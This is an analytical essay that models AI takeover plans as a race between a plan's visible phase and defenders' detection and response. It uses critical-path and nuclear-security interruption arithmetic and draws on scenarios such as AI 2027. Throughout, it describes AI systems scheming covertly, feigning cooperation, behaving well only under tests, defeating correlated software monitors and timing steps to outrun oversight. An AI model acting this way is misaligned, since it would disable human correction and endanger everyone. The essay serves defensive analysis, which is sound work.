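# AI takeover plans timed against human detection and response

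## Why not judge a takeover plan by how long it takes in total?

A takeover plan's total length can include a lot of time when defenders have nothing to react to. They can only use the time between the first sign they could detect and the point at which humans can no longer reverse the AI systems' control. A plan that takes a year may therefore be no easier to stop than one that takes a month, because almost all of the year may be preparation that nobody can see. Whether defenders have enough time depends on how quickly they notice and act.

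### What counts as a takeover

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" only for cases where AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. Bales distinguishes this from two other ways people might lose power through AI. A group of humans might use AI to seize power for themselves, or AI might spread so widely that the world becomes too complex for humans to understand and steer. The second involves no plan, so there is nothing to time. Most of the arithmetic for an AI takeover would also apply to a human power grab, since that does involve a plan.

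Losing power can also mean several things. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, uses "takeover" as shorthand for total human disempowerment. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people, people might lose the means to build a flourishing life, or humanity might lose its influence over where civilisation goes. Irreversible control is closest to the third. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he thinks there is only a speculative case for expecting AI systems strong enough to bring about the most radical outcomes. He still thinks it worth working out what would follow.

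The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses a broader term, loss of control, for cases where one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems use their abilities to undermine human oversight, rather than passive loss of control, in which people give up control by relying on AI for too many decisions. A takeover is a severe case of active loss of control.

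Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible result. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will identify dangerous behaviour and prevent it. The view that monitoring will work depends partly on timing, because the alarm has to come early enough for people to act. Bengio and colleagues think an AI system would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans, and stop people from putting countermeasures in place. Evading oversight would delay the defenders' discovery, and blocking countermeasures would delay their response. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of these abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgement may be out of date, because it came before the summer's incidents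 in which AI agents acted without permission.

### The longest chain of steps

Some steps in a plan can run at the same time, while others can't start until earlier steps finish. The chain of dependent steps that takes the longest is the critical path, and its duration is the shortest time in which the plan can finish.

Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, trace the critical path method to December 1956 and an exploratory scheduling project at the chemical company DuPont, which worked on it with the computer maker Remington Rand Univac. The first paper on the method was Kelley and Walker (1959), *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*. According to Weaver's (2014) history of scheduling, the team behind PERT, a similar planning system of the same years, invented the term "critical path". A later paper on the mathematics, also called *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*,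 describes a project by the order, duration and cost of its parts. For a race against defenders, the order and durations matter most.

Suppose a plan has four steps. Step A lasts 300 days and leaves no detectable sign. Steps B and C then start together, both detectable, and last 30 and 10 days respectively. Step D lasts 5 days and can start only when B and C are both complete. After D ends, nobody can stop the plan.

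The critical path runs through A, B and D, so the plan lasts 335 days. C is not on it. C finishes 20 days before B does and then D has to wait for B anyway. Of the 335 days, defenders have 35, which is the length of the longest chain in view, B followed by D. Here is what happens when the planner speeds up one step at a time:

| Change to the plan | Total length | Days in view |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 335 | 35 |
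| A cut from 300 days to 30 | 65 | 35 |
| C cut from 10 days to nothing | 335 | 35 |
| B cut from 30 days to 10 | 315 | 15 |
| B cut from 30 days to nothing | 315 | 15 |

Cutting A shortens the plan by four fifths but still leaves defenders 35 days. Cutting C changes neither figure. Cutting B from 30 days to 10 shortens the plan by only about 6 per cent, but it removes more than half of the defenders' time. Cutting B further gains nothing unless the planner also speeds up C, because D has to wait for both.

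For the defenders, the cut to B is alarming and the cut to A is minor, though someone who looked only at the total time would conclude the opposite.

### The part that can be seen

Step A is the plan's hidden phase, before any step leaves a sign that defenders could detect. Steps B, C and D make up its visible phase, which runs from the first such sign to the step after which defenders can no longer stop the plan.

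The visible phase has to cover both detection and response. Detection time runs from the first available sign until a defender recognises it as an attack, and response time runs from then until an action that stops the plan takes effect. Suppose the visible phase lasts 35 days. Defenders who need 12 days to recognise the attack and 8 more to stop it will win, whether the hidden phase (A) took 300 days or 30. Defenders who need 40 days in all will lose in both cases. Yet those slower defenders would stop a 60-day plan that is visible from the start, although it is less than a fifth as long as the 335-day plan that beat them. Judging the two plans by total length would wrongly make the 60-day plan look more dangerous.

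The visible phase can end well before anything that looks like a takeover. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. One of his examples is a superhuman AI that is still confined and that nobody knows how to align, while other developers are about to build their own and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. In his view, the point of no return has already passed in this case, even if the conquest itself takes years, so those years should not count as time for defenders. Kokotajlo also allows that influence over the future might be lost gradually, over several years. In that case the visible phase has no sharp end, and a figure like 35 days is too precise.

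Defenders can stop a takeover plan only if the critical path of its visible phase takes longer than their detection time and response time combined, no matter how long the rest of the plan takes. Turning this condition into a probability is a further problem when defenders have several chances to notice the plan and none of them is certain.

Total length is still the right measure for some contests. Operations researchers studying how one state might delay another's nuclear weapons programme treat the programme as the same kind of network. In *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009), the state that wants the bomb tries to finish a first small batch of weapons as quickly as possible. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues) describes how it can speed up by putting more resources into the critical tasks. In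 *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, an opponent delays some of the tasks to make the whole project last as long as possible. An opponent who can choose which tasks to delay already knows that the project exists, so there is no hidden phase and the total length equals the visible length. Total length works less well for a plan whose main feature is that nobody knows about it.

### Where the argument comes from

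The argument seems to have no single author. The split between hidden and visible parts goes back at least to chapter 6 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which imagines a takeover in four phases. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, lists them:

1. Pre-criticality: researchers build a "seed" AI, which becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself.
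2. Recursive self-improvement: the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities grow explosively.
3. Covert preparation: the AI forms a robust long-term plan and pretends to be cooperative.
4. Overt implementation: the AI carries out the plan in the open.

Bostrom's fourth phase, the overt one, begins when the AI has become strong enough to do without secrecy. His division depends on what the AI wants to conceal, whereas the timing argument depends on what defenders could notice, which may include traces of covert steps. If the AI drops its cover only once it can no longer lose, the point of no return has already passed when the overt phase begins. Taken literally, then, Bostrom's overt phase gives defenders no usable days, and reading "overt" as "visible" would overstate how long they have to respond. Their only chance is to notice signs that the AI fails to hide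 during covert preparation.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superhuman AI as an extreme danger, has a similar view. Its *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* predicts that the AI would act covertly until it was confident of success, and calls it a false assumption that governments would have time to respond effectively. In the example's terms, this plan spends zero days in view, and it makes no difference whether it took a month or a decade.

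Other works compare a plan's timing with the defenders' own delays. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this on a smaller scale than a takeover, for a single AI agent that writes code. Suppose that the developer promises to take the agent down once it is confirmed to be scheming, that is, secretly working against its developers. Detection and take-down both take time, so the agent's code can reach a product and do harm before the agent is taken down. The paper therefore proposes holding the code back until it has passed review.

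*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) comes closest to making the whole argument. It compares a sudden AI takeover with the coup in Chile on 11 September 1973. Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 per cent only six months earlier, but he could do little to keep the military from defecting. According to the paper, an AI takeover would be harder to prevent if there were few detectable signs beforehand and if the AI gained power rapidly, leaving little time to prepare. In the timing argument, both are measured in days so that they can be compared. The Chilean case, as the paper describes it, is mostly a problem of response. Noticing the plot earlier would not have helped Allende much without some means of stopping it.

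Data on past attacks can easily mix different phases of an operation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) defines an attacker's time horizon as the whole period over which the attacker pursues a harmful goal, including preparation. As evidence, it cites both the length of preparation for physical attacks and "dwell time", the number of days a computer intruder is inside a network before detection, and it acknowledges that these are different phases. Total time helps in judging how dangerous an attacker is, because one who can keep going for a long time can wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts. However, it is of very little use for estimating how many days anyone will have to react.

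### Two ways it could fail

The preparation may not stay hidden. Suppose defenders pick up a sign on day 200 of step A. They then have 135 days instead of 35, so the length of A matters after all. The definitions still work, because the visible phase begins with the first sign, whenever it appears, but they don't justify assuming beforehand that preparation is invisible. *can the ai afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that waiting may be risky for a scheming AI, and that an AI that understood this might make its attempt sooner, while it was less capable. Total length also matters because the visible phase cannot outlast the plan. If the entire plan takes less time than the defenders need, they lose even if they see all of it.

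Conversely, defenders may see a step and not recognize it as part of an attack. MIRI expects that any visible activity before the end would probably serve to distract. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might spot a rogue AI from public information, asked three experts whether the timing of an AI's activity would give it away. They thought timing was too unreliable to depend on, partly because an agent's ordinary work can resemble human work without any deception. Three interviews are thin evidence, but the example also shows the difficulty. If defenders mistake B and C for ordinary business until day 30 of the visible phase, they have 5 days left, and a response that needs 8 days arrives 3 days late.

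## How is the race between a plan and its defenders calculated?

People who guard nuclear sites have had to account for several uncertain chances to notice an attack since at least the 1970s, and they have a standard way to do it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains the method in its 2021 *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems*, which deals with theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear plants. The arithmetic uses only times and probabilities, so it also works for other plans that defenders might interrupt, although the numbers are much harder to get for an AI takeover.

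### Counting back from the end

Fences, sensors and guards together have to detect an intruder, slow the intruder down, and respond. *Physical Protection Systems*, an appendix to a report on terrorism by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, requires all three to happen in sequence before the intruder finishes. The IAEA adds that delay helps the response only if it comes after the first detection, so a wall that the intruder gets through unnoticed gives the defenders no more time than the hidden step A did.

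The analyst puts the adversary's tasks on a timeline, with a duration for each, and marks the sensing opportunities, which are the moments when defenders have some chance of noticing a sign of the attack. At each one, the analyst compares the time the adversary still needs to finish with the time defenders need to interrupt the attack after noticing a sign at that moment. Detection is timely if the defenders' time is shorter. The critical detection point is the last sensing opportunity at which detection is timely.

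The critical detection point is easiest to find by working backwards. *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm* (Snell and Bingham, 1989) describes software that does this, written for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The software starts at the end of the adversary's path and adds up the delays until they exceed the response time. Any detection after that point is too late for responders to interrupt the adversary. If the delays along the whole path add up to less than the response time, there is no critical detection point inside the site and the chance of interruption is zero, however good the sensors are.

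Where the path ends depends on what counts as a loss for the defenders. Snell and Bingham distinguish sabotage, which defenders must stop before the intruders reach their target, from theft, which they can still stop while the intruders are leaving. The same building can therefore have a later critical detection point against thieves than against saboteurs. For a takeover, the path ends at the point of no return. If that point comes a month earlier than defenders think, their last useful chance to detect the plan also comes a month earlier.

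### The probability of interruption

Each sensing opportunity has a detection probability, P_D. The probability of interruption, P_I, is the chance that defenders detect the adversary at one or more of the timely opportunities. It is easier to calculate the chance that they miss every one and subtract that from 1. With K timely opportunities:

P_I = 1 − (1 − P_D1) × (1 − P_D2) × … × (1 − P_DK)

Suppose a plan gives off three signs, with 20, 12 and 5 days left to completion. Defenders have chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively, of detecting them. After detecting a sign, they need 10 days to interrupt the plan.

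Only the signs at 20 and 12 days count, because defenders need 10 days and the sign at 5 days comes too late. The chance of missing both is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so P_I is 0.65. P_I would stay at 0.65 even if the best sensor, the one at 5 days, were made perfect or switched off.

If defenders need only 4 days, all three signs count. The chance of missing them all is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.035, and P_I is 0.965. Here is the whole range:

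| Time defenders need after a sign | Signs that count | P_I |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 days | 20, 12 and 5 days left | 0.965 |
| 5 days to just under 12 | 20 and 12 days left | 0.65 |
| 12 days to just under 20 | 20 days left | 0.3 |
| 20 days or more | None | 0 |

P_I rises in steps as defenders respond faster. Cutting their response time from 10 days to 6 does not change it, but cutting it from 6 days to 4 adds more than 30 percentage points. Better sensors can also help if they are early enough. If defenders still need 10 days but raise their chance of detecting the 12-day sign from 0.5 to 0.9, P_I rises to 0.93, nearly as high as if they had cut their response time to 4 days. A faster adversary would shorten the 20, 12 and 5 days.

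In the IAEA handbook, detection begins when a sensor picks something up and ends only when a person has worked out that the cause is malicious. P_D is therefore the chance that the sensor picks up an intrusion multiplied by the chance that staff then identify it correctly. If a sensor picks up 90 per cent of intrusions and staff correctly identify half of those, P_D is 0.45. Making a sensor more sensitive can backfire, because it may also produce more alarms not caused by intruders. *Physical Protection Systems* warns that staff may start to ignore such alarms or deliberately switch off the sensor.

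### When the times are uncertain

Real durations vary, which blurs the steps in the table. In the 1970s, engineers at Sandia accounted for this variation using the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), which was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. It takes an average and a spread for the duration of each task and of the response, instead of a single fixed time.

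*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) works through an imaginary break-in that takes 10.6 minutes on average. Three sensors have detection chances of 0.3, 0.97 and 0.97, and the intruder still needs about 7.6, 3.6 and 0.1 minutes, respectively, after passing them. Guards take 4 minutes on average to respond, and an alarm has a 0.9 chance of reaching them. Much as in the 20/12/5 example, the only sensor placed early enough is a poor one, and the excellent sensors come too late. The probability that the guards interrupt the intruder, P_I, is 0.35.

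With fixed times, P_I would be only 0.27, all from the early sensor. When times vary, the rest comes from the sensor with 3.6 minutes left. Detection there is too late on average, but the guards may still arrive in time if the intruder is slow or they are quick. That sensor would give a P_I of about 0.11 by itself, even though it almost always detects the intruder.

Bennett and Sasser then change one input at a time. Raising the early sensor's chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.8 increases P_I to 0.75. Cutting the guards' response to 2 minutes, with the original sensors, increases it to 0.91, because detection at the 3.6-minute sensor now leaves the guards enough time in nearly every case. The quicker response raises P_I more than the better sensor here, but that depends on having an excellent sensor just past the critical detection point.

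### The weakest path, and the fight at the end

An adversary usually has more than one way in. The IAEA gives the example of a site with a fence and a gate on the outside and two doors and two walls further in, which makes eight possible paths. The analyst calculates P_I for each path and rates the site by the lowest value, which belongs to the most vulnerable path.

Real sites can have far more than eight paths. One of Snell and Bingham's test cases had about 6.7 million combinations of path and tactic, counting the way in and the way out. An older program that checked them all took more than a day, while Snell and Bingham's program took about four minutes.

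The adversary's knowledge also matters. Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, simulated attacks on an imaginary research institute. P_I averaged 0.86 when the attackers chose their path at random, and 0.83 when they knew the site thoroughly and took the weakest path. Help from an insider on the weakest path lowered P_I further, to 0.81 if the insider removed a detector, 0.77 if the insider removed a delay, and 0.73 if the insider removed both.

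In that study, the simulation moved the critical detection point to suit the attackers' path. The same pair, Ozkutuk and Chirayath, later found in *Stochastic, multi-path vulnerability assessment of a physical protection system* (2026) that P_I varies more when the critical detection point can shift than when the analyst fixes it in advance. A single P_I value such as 0.65 therefore looks more certain than it is.

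Interrupting an adversary isn't the same as winning. In the handbook, interruption means that enough trained and equipped responders arrive at the right place in time. The probability of neutralisation, P_N, is the chance that they then defeat the adversary. The effectiveness of the whole system is the product of the two:

P_E = P_I × P_N

If P_I is 0.65 and P_N is 0.8, the defenders succeed 52 per cent of the time. The IAEA defines P_N as the share of a very large number of engagements that the defenders win. Since nobody can stage that many, analysts estimate it from some mixture of expert judgement, mathematical models, simulations, exercises and real events. According to the handbook, no method accounts for every factor that affects a fight.

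Analysts also have to choose where the fight starts. One approach assumes that the defenders notice nothing until the critical detection point. The handbook says this is often unrealistic, because that point tends to be at or near the target and the defenders would probably have noticed something earlier.

### Schwartau's rule

Computer security has a simpler version of the calculation. The security writer Winn Schwartau published it in 1998, in *Time-based security explained*. In a later article, Schwartau writes the rule as

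P > D + R

where P is protection time (how long the defences hold), D is detection time and R is reaction time. A system is secure if its defences hold for longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it. This P is a length of time, not a probability like P_I or P_N.

In Schwartau's example of a jeweller's shop, the window breaks at the first blow, so P is zero. The alarm takes 1 second and the police take 2 minutes, so the thieves have 121 seconds, which Schwartau calls the exposure time. The owner has to ask how much someone can steal in that time. In his computer network example, the system detects an intruder in 10 seconds, but it takes 2 minutes to notify someone, 5 for that person to get into a position to act and 2 to fix the problem. The exposure time is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, nearly all of it reaction. Schwartau thinks reaction is the most critical part of the calculation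 and that people in security overlook it completely.

*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) turns the rule into a formal game between attacker and defender. It opens with a case in which the defenders knew about the attack but could not respond. In February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked it, told ground control, and landed in Geneva at 6:02 in the morning. The Swiss Air Force could not send an escort because it did not operate before 8 on weekdays.

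The main difference from the IAEA's method is that Schwartau treats detection as a delay. His alarm always goes off, and the only question is when. In the IAEA's method there is a chance of detection at each point, and the alarm may never go off at all. The 20/12/5 example shows why this matters. Suppose that 3 of the defenders' 10 days go on recognising a sign as an attack and 7 on stopping it. Detection time, counted from the first available sign, then depends on which sign the defenders happen to pick up:

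| First sign picked up | Chance | Detection time | Defenders' total time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days left | 0.30 | 3 days | 10 days | Stopped |
| 12 days left | 0.35 | 11 days | 18 days | Stopped |
| 5 days left | 0.315 | 18 days | 25 days | 5 days too late |
| None | 0.035 | Never | – | Not stopped |

The plan takes 20 days from its first sign, so the protection time (P) is 20 days. When the defenders detect the plan at all, detection (D) takes 10.8 days on average. Adding the 7 days of response (R) gives 17.8 days, which is less than 20, so the system would count as secure under Schwartau's rule using this average. Yet the defenders lose 35 per cent of the time. The rule works well when detection times hardly vary, as with a shop alarm. When they vary a lot, the relevant quantity is the probability that D + R is less than P, which here is 0.65, the same as P_I.

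### What is different about an AI adversary

The IAEA's calculation is reliable only if analysts know the possible paths and have measured the times, and if the sensors fail independently of one another. For P_I to help predict who wins, the defenders must also be able to win once they arrive. These conditions are reasonable for a building. Gordon and Wyss (2005) described P_E as well understood in practical physical security, but saw a remaining need for methods that could handle physical security systems run by computers. The calculation's conditions are much harder to meet for an AI takeover.

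The list of paths is the least reliable part of the calculation. Someone can list the ways through a building's walls, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system might gain irreversible control. Analysts can calculate P_I for the paths they have thought of, but the most vulnerable path may not be among them. Since the rating is the lowest P_I of any path, adding a missing path can never raise it, so a rating from an incomplete list is an upper limit. The true value could be much lower if the AI is better at finding paths than the analysts are.

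The defenders' times are easier to estimate than the adversary's, because defenders can measure their own delays with drills and from records of past incidents. In nuclear security, the IAEA takes the adversary's times from performance tests, but nobody can run an AI takeover to time it.

Timing data are scarce even for ordinary computer intrusions. Farhang and Grossklags looked at 1,795 publicly disclosed cases of hacking or malicious software. Only 150 had an exact figure for how long discovery took, and only 5 had one for how long the intruder took to get data out, which was their closest measure of protection time.

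The calculation also assumes that the remaining tasks take the same time whether or not the defenders have noticed, but an AI that knew it had been spotted might hurry, or it might stop and wait. The IAEA counts an abandoned attack as a win for the defenders, which makes sense for a gang that has lost its chance. An AI that gave up without being identified could try again. If it could make five separate attempts, each with a P_I of 0.65, the chance of interrupting all five would be about 12 per cent.

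The formula multiplies the chances of missing each sign, so it assumes the misses are independent. In the 10-day case, the two useful signs give a P_I of 0.65 if they are, but only 0.5 if the defenders pick up the 20-day sign only when they would also have picked up the 12-day one. The gap is larger with more sensors. Ten timely sensors, each with a 0.3 chance of detection, give a P_I of 0.97 if they are independent, but only 0.3 if one blind spot makes them all fail together.

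The IAEA's remedy is to use different kinds of sensors, so that an intruder can't defeat several of them in the same way. This is harder to do against an AI if most of the sensors are software, and even harder if copies of the same AI do the monitoring.

An AI working inside the company that built it is in some ways more like an insider than an intruder. The handbook says insiders have special access, authority and knowledge, and can defeat security in ways outsiders can't. For insiders, the IAEA has experts build scenarios around these advantages and test them, with path analysis as only one of the tools.

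Even the individual detection probabilities are uncertain. The handbook says that nobody can assign one fixed detection probability to a sensor, partly because that probability may depend heavily on the adversary's abilities. It recommends regular tests, but tests of an AI might be misleading. An AI that could tell a test from a real opportunity might behave well only in the test, or let itself be caught there, and the measured P_D would then be too high.

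Bennett and Sasser don't work out P_N, the probability that the response force defeats the adversary once it has interrupted the attack. They assume a force strong enough at least to hold the adversary up until more help arrives, and leave it to others to work out what that takes. For a takeover, this assumption skips most of what people disagree about. If MIRI is right about covert takeovers, P_N would be close to zero by the time anyone could see anything. If P_N is 0.1, cutting the defenders' time from 10 days to 4 raises P_E, the probability that the defense succeeds, only from 0.065 to about 0.097. Faster responses are therefore much more valuable if people could still shut the system down after noticing in time than if MIRI is right.

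P_N also probably falls as the plan goes on, because an AI gaining control has more resources each week. Suppose the defenders would win 90 per cent of the time if they detect the 20-day sign, but only 40 per cent of the time if the first sign they detect is the 12-day one. Then P_E is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.41. In this case, early detection both leaves time to respond and makes the response more likely to work.

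### Reasoning without exact numbers

Nobody can give a credible P_I for an AI takeover, but some conclusions don't depend on one. In the 20/12/5 example, the sign with 5 days left is useless to defenders who need 10, whether they would detect it 10 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Rough estimates are good enough when the time left and the time defenders need are far apart. If the last steps of a plan would take hours and the only people able to stop it need weeks to agree, a better alarm on those last steps would be a waste of money.

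Close comparisons need care. Defenders who need 10 days and detect the 12-day sign finish with 2 days to spare. If they need 13 days instead, P_I drops from 0.65 to 0.3. The 20-day sign leaves 10 days to spare, so it would still be useful even if the estimates were far off. Changing one input at a time, as Bennett and Sasser do, shows which estimates matter, even when every input is a guess.

Schwartau thinks that nobody can measure how long a network's defences will hold, so he sets protection time to zero and calculates exposure time from detection and reaction times alone. Defenders against an AI could do the same by measuring how long they take to notice and act, then estimating how much an AI could do in that time if nothing slowed it down. That estimate would still be a matter of judgement, but defenders would no longer need to predict the order and length of the AI's steps.

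## How much of a takeover plan would people be able to see?

People might see most of a takeover plan and still not stop it. In several published scenarios, the AI systems expand in the open, often with permission, and the people watching don't realise they are losing control until it is too late. How long a plan is visible depends on which steps leave signs, but defenders can use that time only if they understand what the signs mean.

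Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so the only timelines to examine are invented. They are evidence only of what their writers find plausible, but they are still useful because a writer who has to put events in order also has to decide when people notice and what they do next.

### Timing the published scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed timeline. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, month by month as the company builds AI systems called Agent-1 to Agent-5. The scenario has two endings, and humans lose in the one called "race".

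In that ending, the trouble starts in September 2027 with Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and is working against the company. Staff find signs of this that month, and worried researchers circulate a memo. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-5 replaces it in November. December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control. The attack comes in mid-2030 and kills most people within hours.

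This plan takes nearly three years, four months or a few hours, depending on which start and end points are used. The period that matters to defenders is the four months from the first signs in September to the end of December 2027. The public gets at most three of those months. The plan has almost no hidden phase, because staff catch Agent-4 within weeks of its arrival, and the two and a half years after December come too late for anyone to stop it.

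Four months is a guess. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the AI progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. If the length of the visible phase changed by the same factor, defenders would have between 24 days and 20 months.

Two other scenarios from 2025 contain less that can be measured. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, begins in February 2025. Clymer presents it as a worst nightmare rather than a prediction. People see a war between the United States and China and then an epidemic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the AI's plan has an order of events but no dates. People also see an epidemic in this scenario, and they respond by relying more on AI.

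A sceptical report from the think tank RAND, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), examines whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer's summary in Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, gives no durations. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes an AI that prepares for years or decades.

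| Scenario | Total length | First sign outsiders could notice | Visible phase | What people do in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Nearly 3 years, to mid-2030 | Leaked memo, October 2027 (staff see signs in September) | 4 months at most | Vote 6–4 to carry on |
| Clymer | About 2 years | A war between great powers | Later part of the story | Fight each other |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No dates | An epidemic | No dates | Rely more on AI |
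| RAND, in Scientific American | No durations | An outbreak, or production on an industrial scale | No durations | Isolate themselves, in the disease scenario |
| Yampolskiy | Years or decades | Growing dependence on AI | Possibly almost the whole plan | Hand over more systems |

The last column is more informative than the durations. None of these stories shows people recognising the plan, having the means to stop it, and running out of time while trying. *AI 2027* comes closest, but there the committee decides not to stop. Its other ending, "slowdown", is the same up to the committee's vote, but the committee chooses to slow down and humans most likely stay in control. *AI 2027* therefore evidently treats four months as enough time.

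### Would the plan be too short, or too big to miss?

One side of the dispute expects the final strike to be over before anyone can respond. MIRI's covert takeover is the extreme case, with no days when people could see it happening.

The scenario *AI 2027* includes a small example of this, although the culprits are human. Chinese intelligence spends years infiltrating OpenBrain, then steals a copy of Agent-2 in February 2027. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours. A monitoring system raises the alarm that same morning, and the company and the White House immediately understand that a foreign state is responsible. But two hours is too little time for them to respond and stop the theft.

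The other side says that, besides a clever plan, an AI would need factories, materials, weapons and helpers, which take time to assemble and are hard to miss. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. New technology also needs experiments, and an AI can't speed up all of those by thinking harder. Governments could freeze the money it used to pay people, or blockade any territory it held.

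RAND's work partly supports this side. Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They decided that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that the other two routes they studied could in principle kill everyone but would be immensely challenging. The climate route, for instance, would require producing hundreds of megatons of greenhouse gases despite international monitoring. Vermeer's team says an AI would also have to gain control of key physical systems, persuade humans to help, and keep its actions hidden for long enough. The team did not quite prove its hypothesis, but it found several points at which people might notice what the AI was doing.

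RAND's argument is about extinction, which is a much higher bar than takeover. RAND counted only the death of every last person, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. An AI could gain irreversible control without killing everyone. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had taken control would be in no hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out the rest of its plan. The large industrial effort might then be visible, but only once it was too late to stop the AI.

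The other reply is that people might see the factories and like them. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems expand industry openly in 2028 and 2029. Governments set up special economic zones and waive regulations, Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. When the zones are full, governments approve more. All the physical evidence a RAND analyst would look for is visible, and most people take it as a sign that things are going well.

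So both sides could be right about visibility and still disagree about the danger, because they disagree about the order of events. If an AI has to build something big before it can gain control, defenders probably have months or years to notice. If people hand it control because it is useful, the building can come later. The fifteen years it took to develop the F-35 are strong evidence about how long it takes to make an unfamiliar weapon, but weak evidence about how long an AI would take to become indispensable to people who already have weapons.

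### Seen is not the same as recognised

The claim that people "would see it coming" can mean that there is a sign someone could find by looking in the right place, that someone actually sees the sign, or that someone recognises it as part of a hostile plan. The detection time ends only when someone recognises the plan and can either stop it or persuade someone else who can.

In *AI 2027*, monitoring picks up signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and in less than a month the safety team thinks that it is. The leadership sees the same evidence and calls it circumstantial, and the committee is never convinced. It votes 6–4 to continue. If two of the six had switched, the vote would have gone 6–4 the other way.

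The leadership's doubts are not stupid. The tests in the story have false positives, and each odd result has an innocent explanation. A rough calculation shows why recognition can lag so far behind seeing. Suppose that 2 per cent of AI systems like this one are scheming. Suppose also that a test raises a flag for 90 per cent of schemers and for 10 per cent of harmless systems. Then, by Bayes' rule, and if the tests are independent of each other:

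| Flags raised | Chance that the system is scheming |
|---|---|
| None yet | 2% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 94% |

A manager who ignores a single flag is right five times out of six. If the tests come a month apart and the company acts only when it is 90 per cent sure, it acts on the third flag, two months after the first, which is half of the visible phase in *AI 2027*. If the tests tend to make the same mistakes, three flags are weaker evidence than the table suggests, and the company would have to wait even longer to be 90 per cent sure, which it doesn't have time to do.

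A lower threshold for acting would help more than a better test. If a false alarm wastes a week's work and a missed takeover means losing everything, a 16 per cent probability is plenty to act on. In the story, officials and the company agree in August 2027 on an emergency system that would shut down any datacentre where something suspicious turned up. Under a rule like that, suspicion would be enough, but the committee, with a Chinese rival two months behind, requires proof.

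People can respond to some attacks without knowing that an AI is behind them. In RAND's disease scenario, communities would isolate themselves from a species-ending pandemic whatever its cause, and Vermeer counts this as the key limitation on the AI's success. This kind of defence starts when people see the harm, so its detection time is shorter than if they first had to identify the culprit. But it leaves the culprit free to try something else.

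### When everything is visible and nobody objects

In the extreme case, every step of the plan is visible, but nobody who could stop it recognises any step as hostile. Kokotajlo's essay on the point of no return allows for this, since humans in it can lose their last chance while nothing dramatic is happening. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Humanity vs AGI Will Never Look Like "Humanity vs AGI" to Humanity*, goes further and argues that the conflict would never look, to the people in it, like the two armies they picture. Some people would be on the AI's side without thinking of it as a side, and others would be busy with ordinary human quarrels.

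The later years of *AI 2027* show how a takeover plan might stay hidden. In 2028, Agent-5 advises politicians and the economy booms. People who had warned of disaster are mocked, and some admit they were wrong. The American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a peace deal that serves their own interests. Each week without treachery makes people more confident, but a patient hostile AI would behave the same as a harmless one during those weeks. They are evidence of safety only to the extent that a hostile AI would have acted by then.

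More sensors don't help much when people mistake signs of a takeover for ordinary progress. They usually explain new evidence with what they already believe, so they can explain away ten signs as easily as one.

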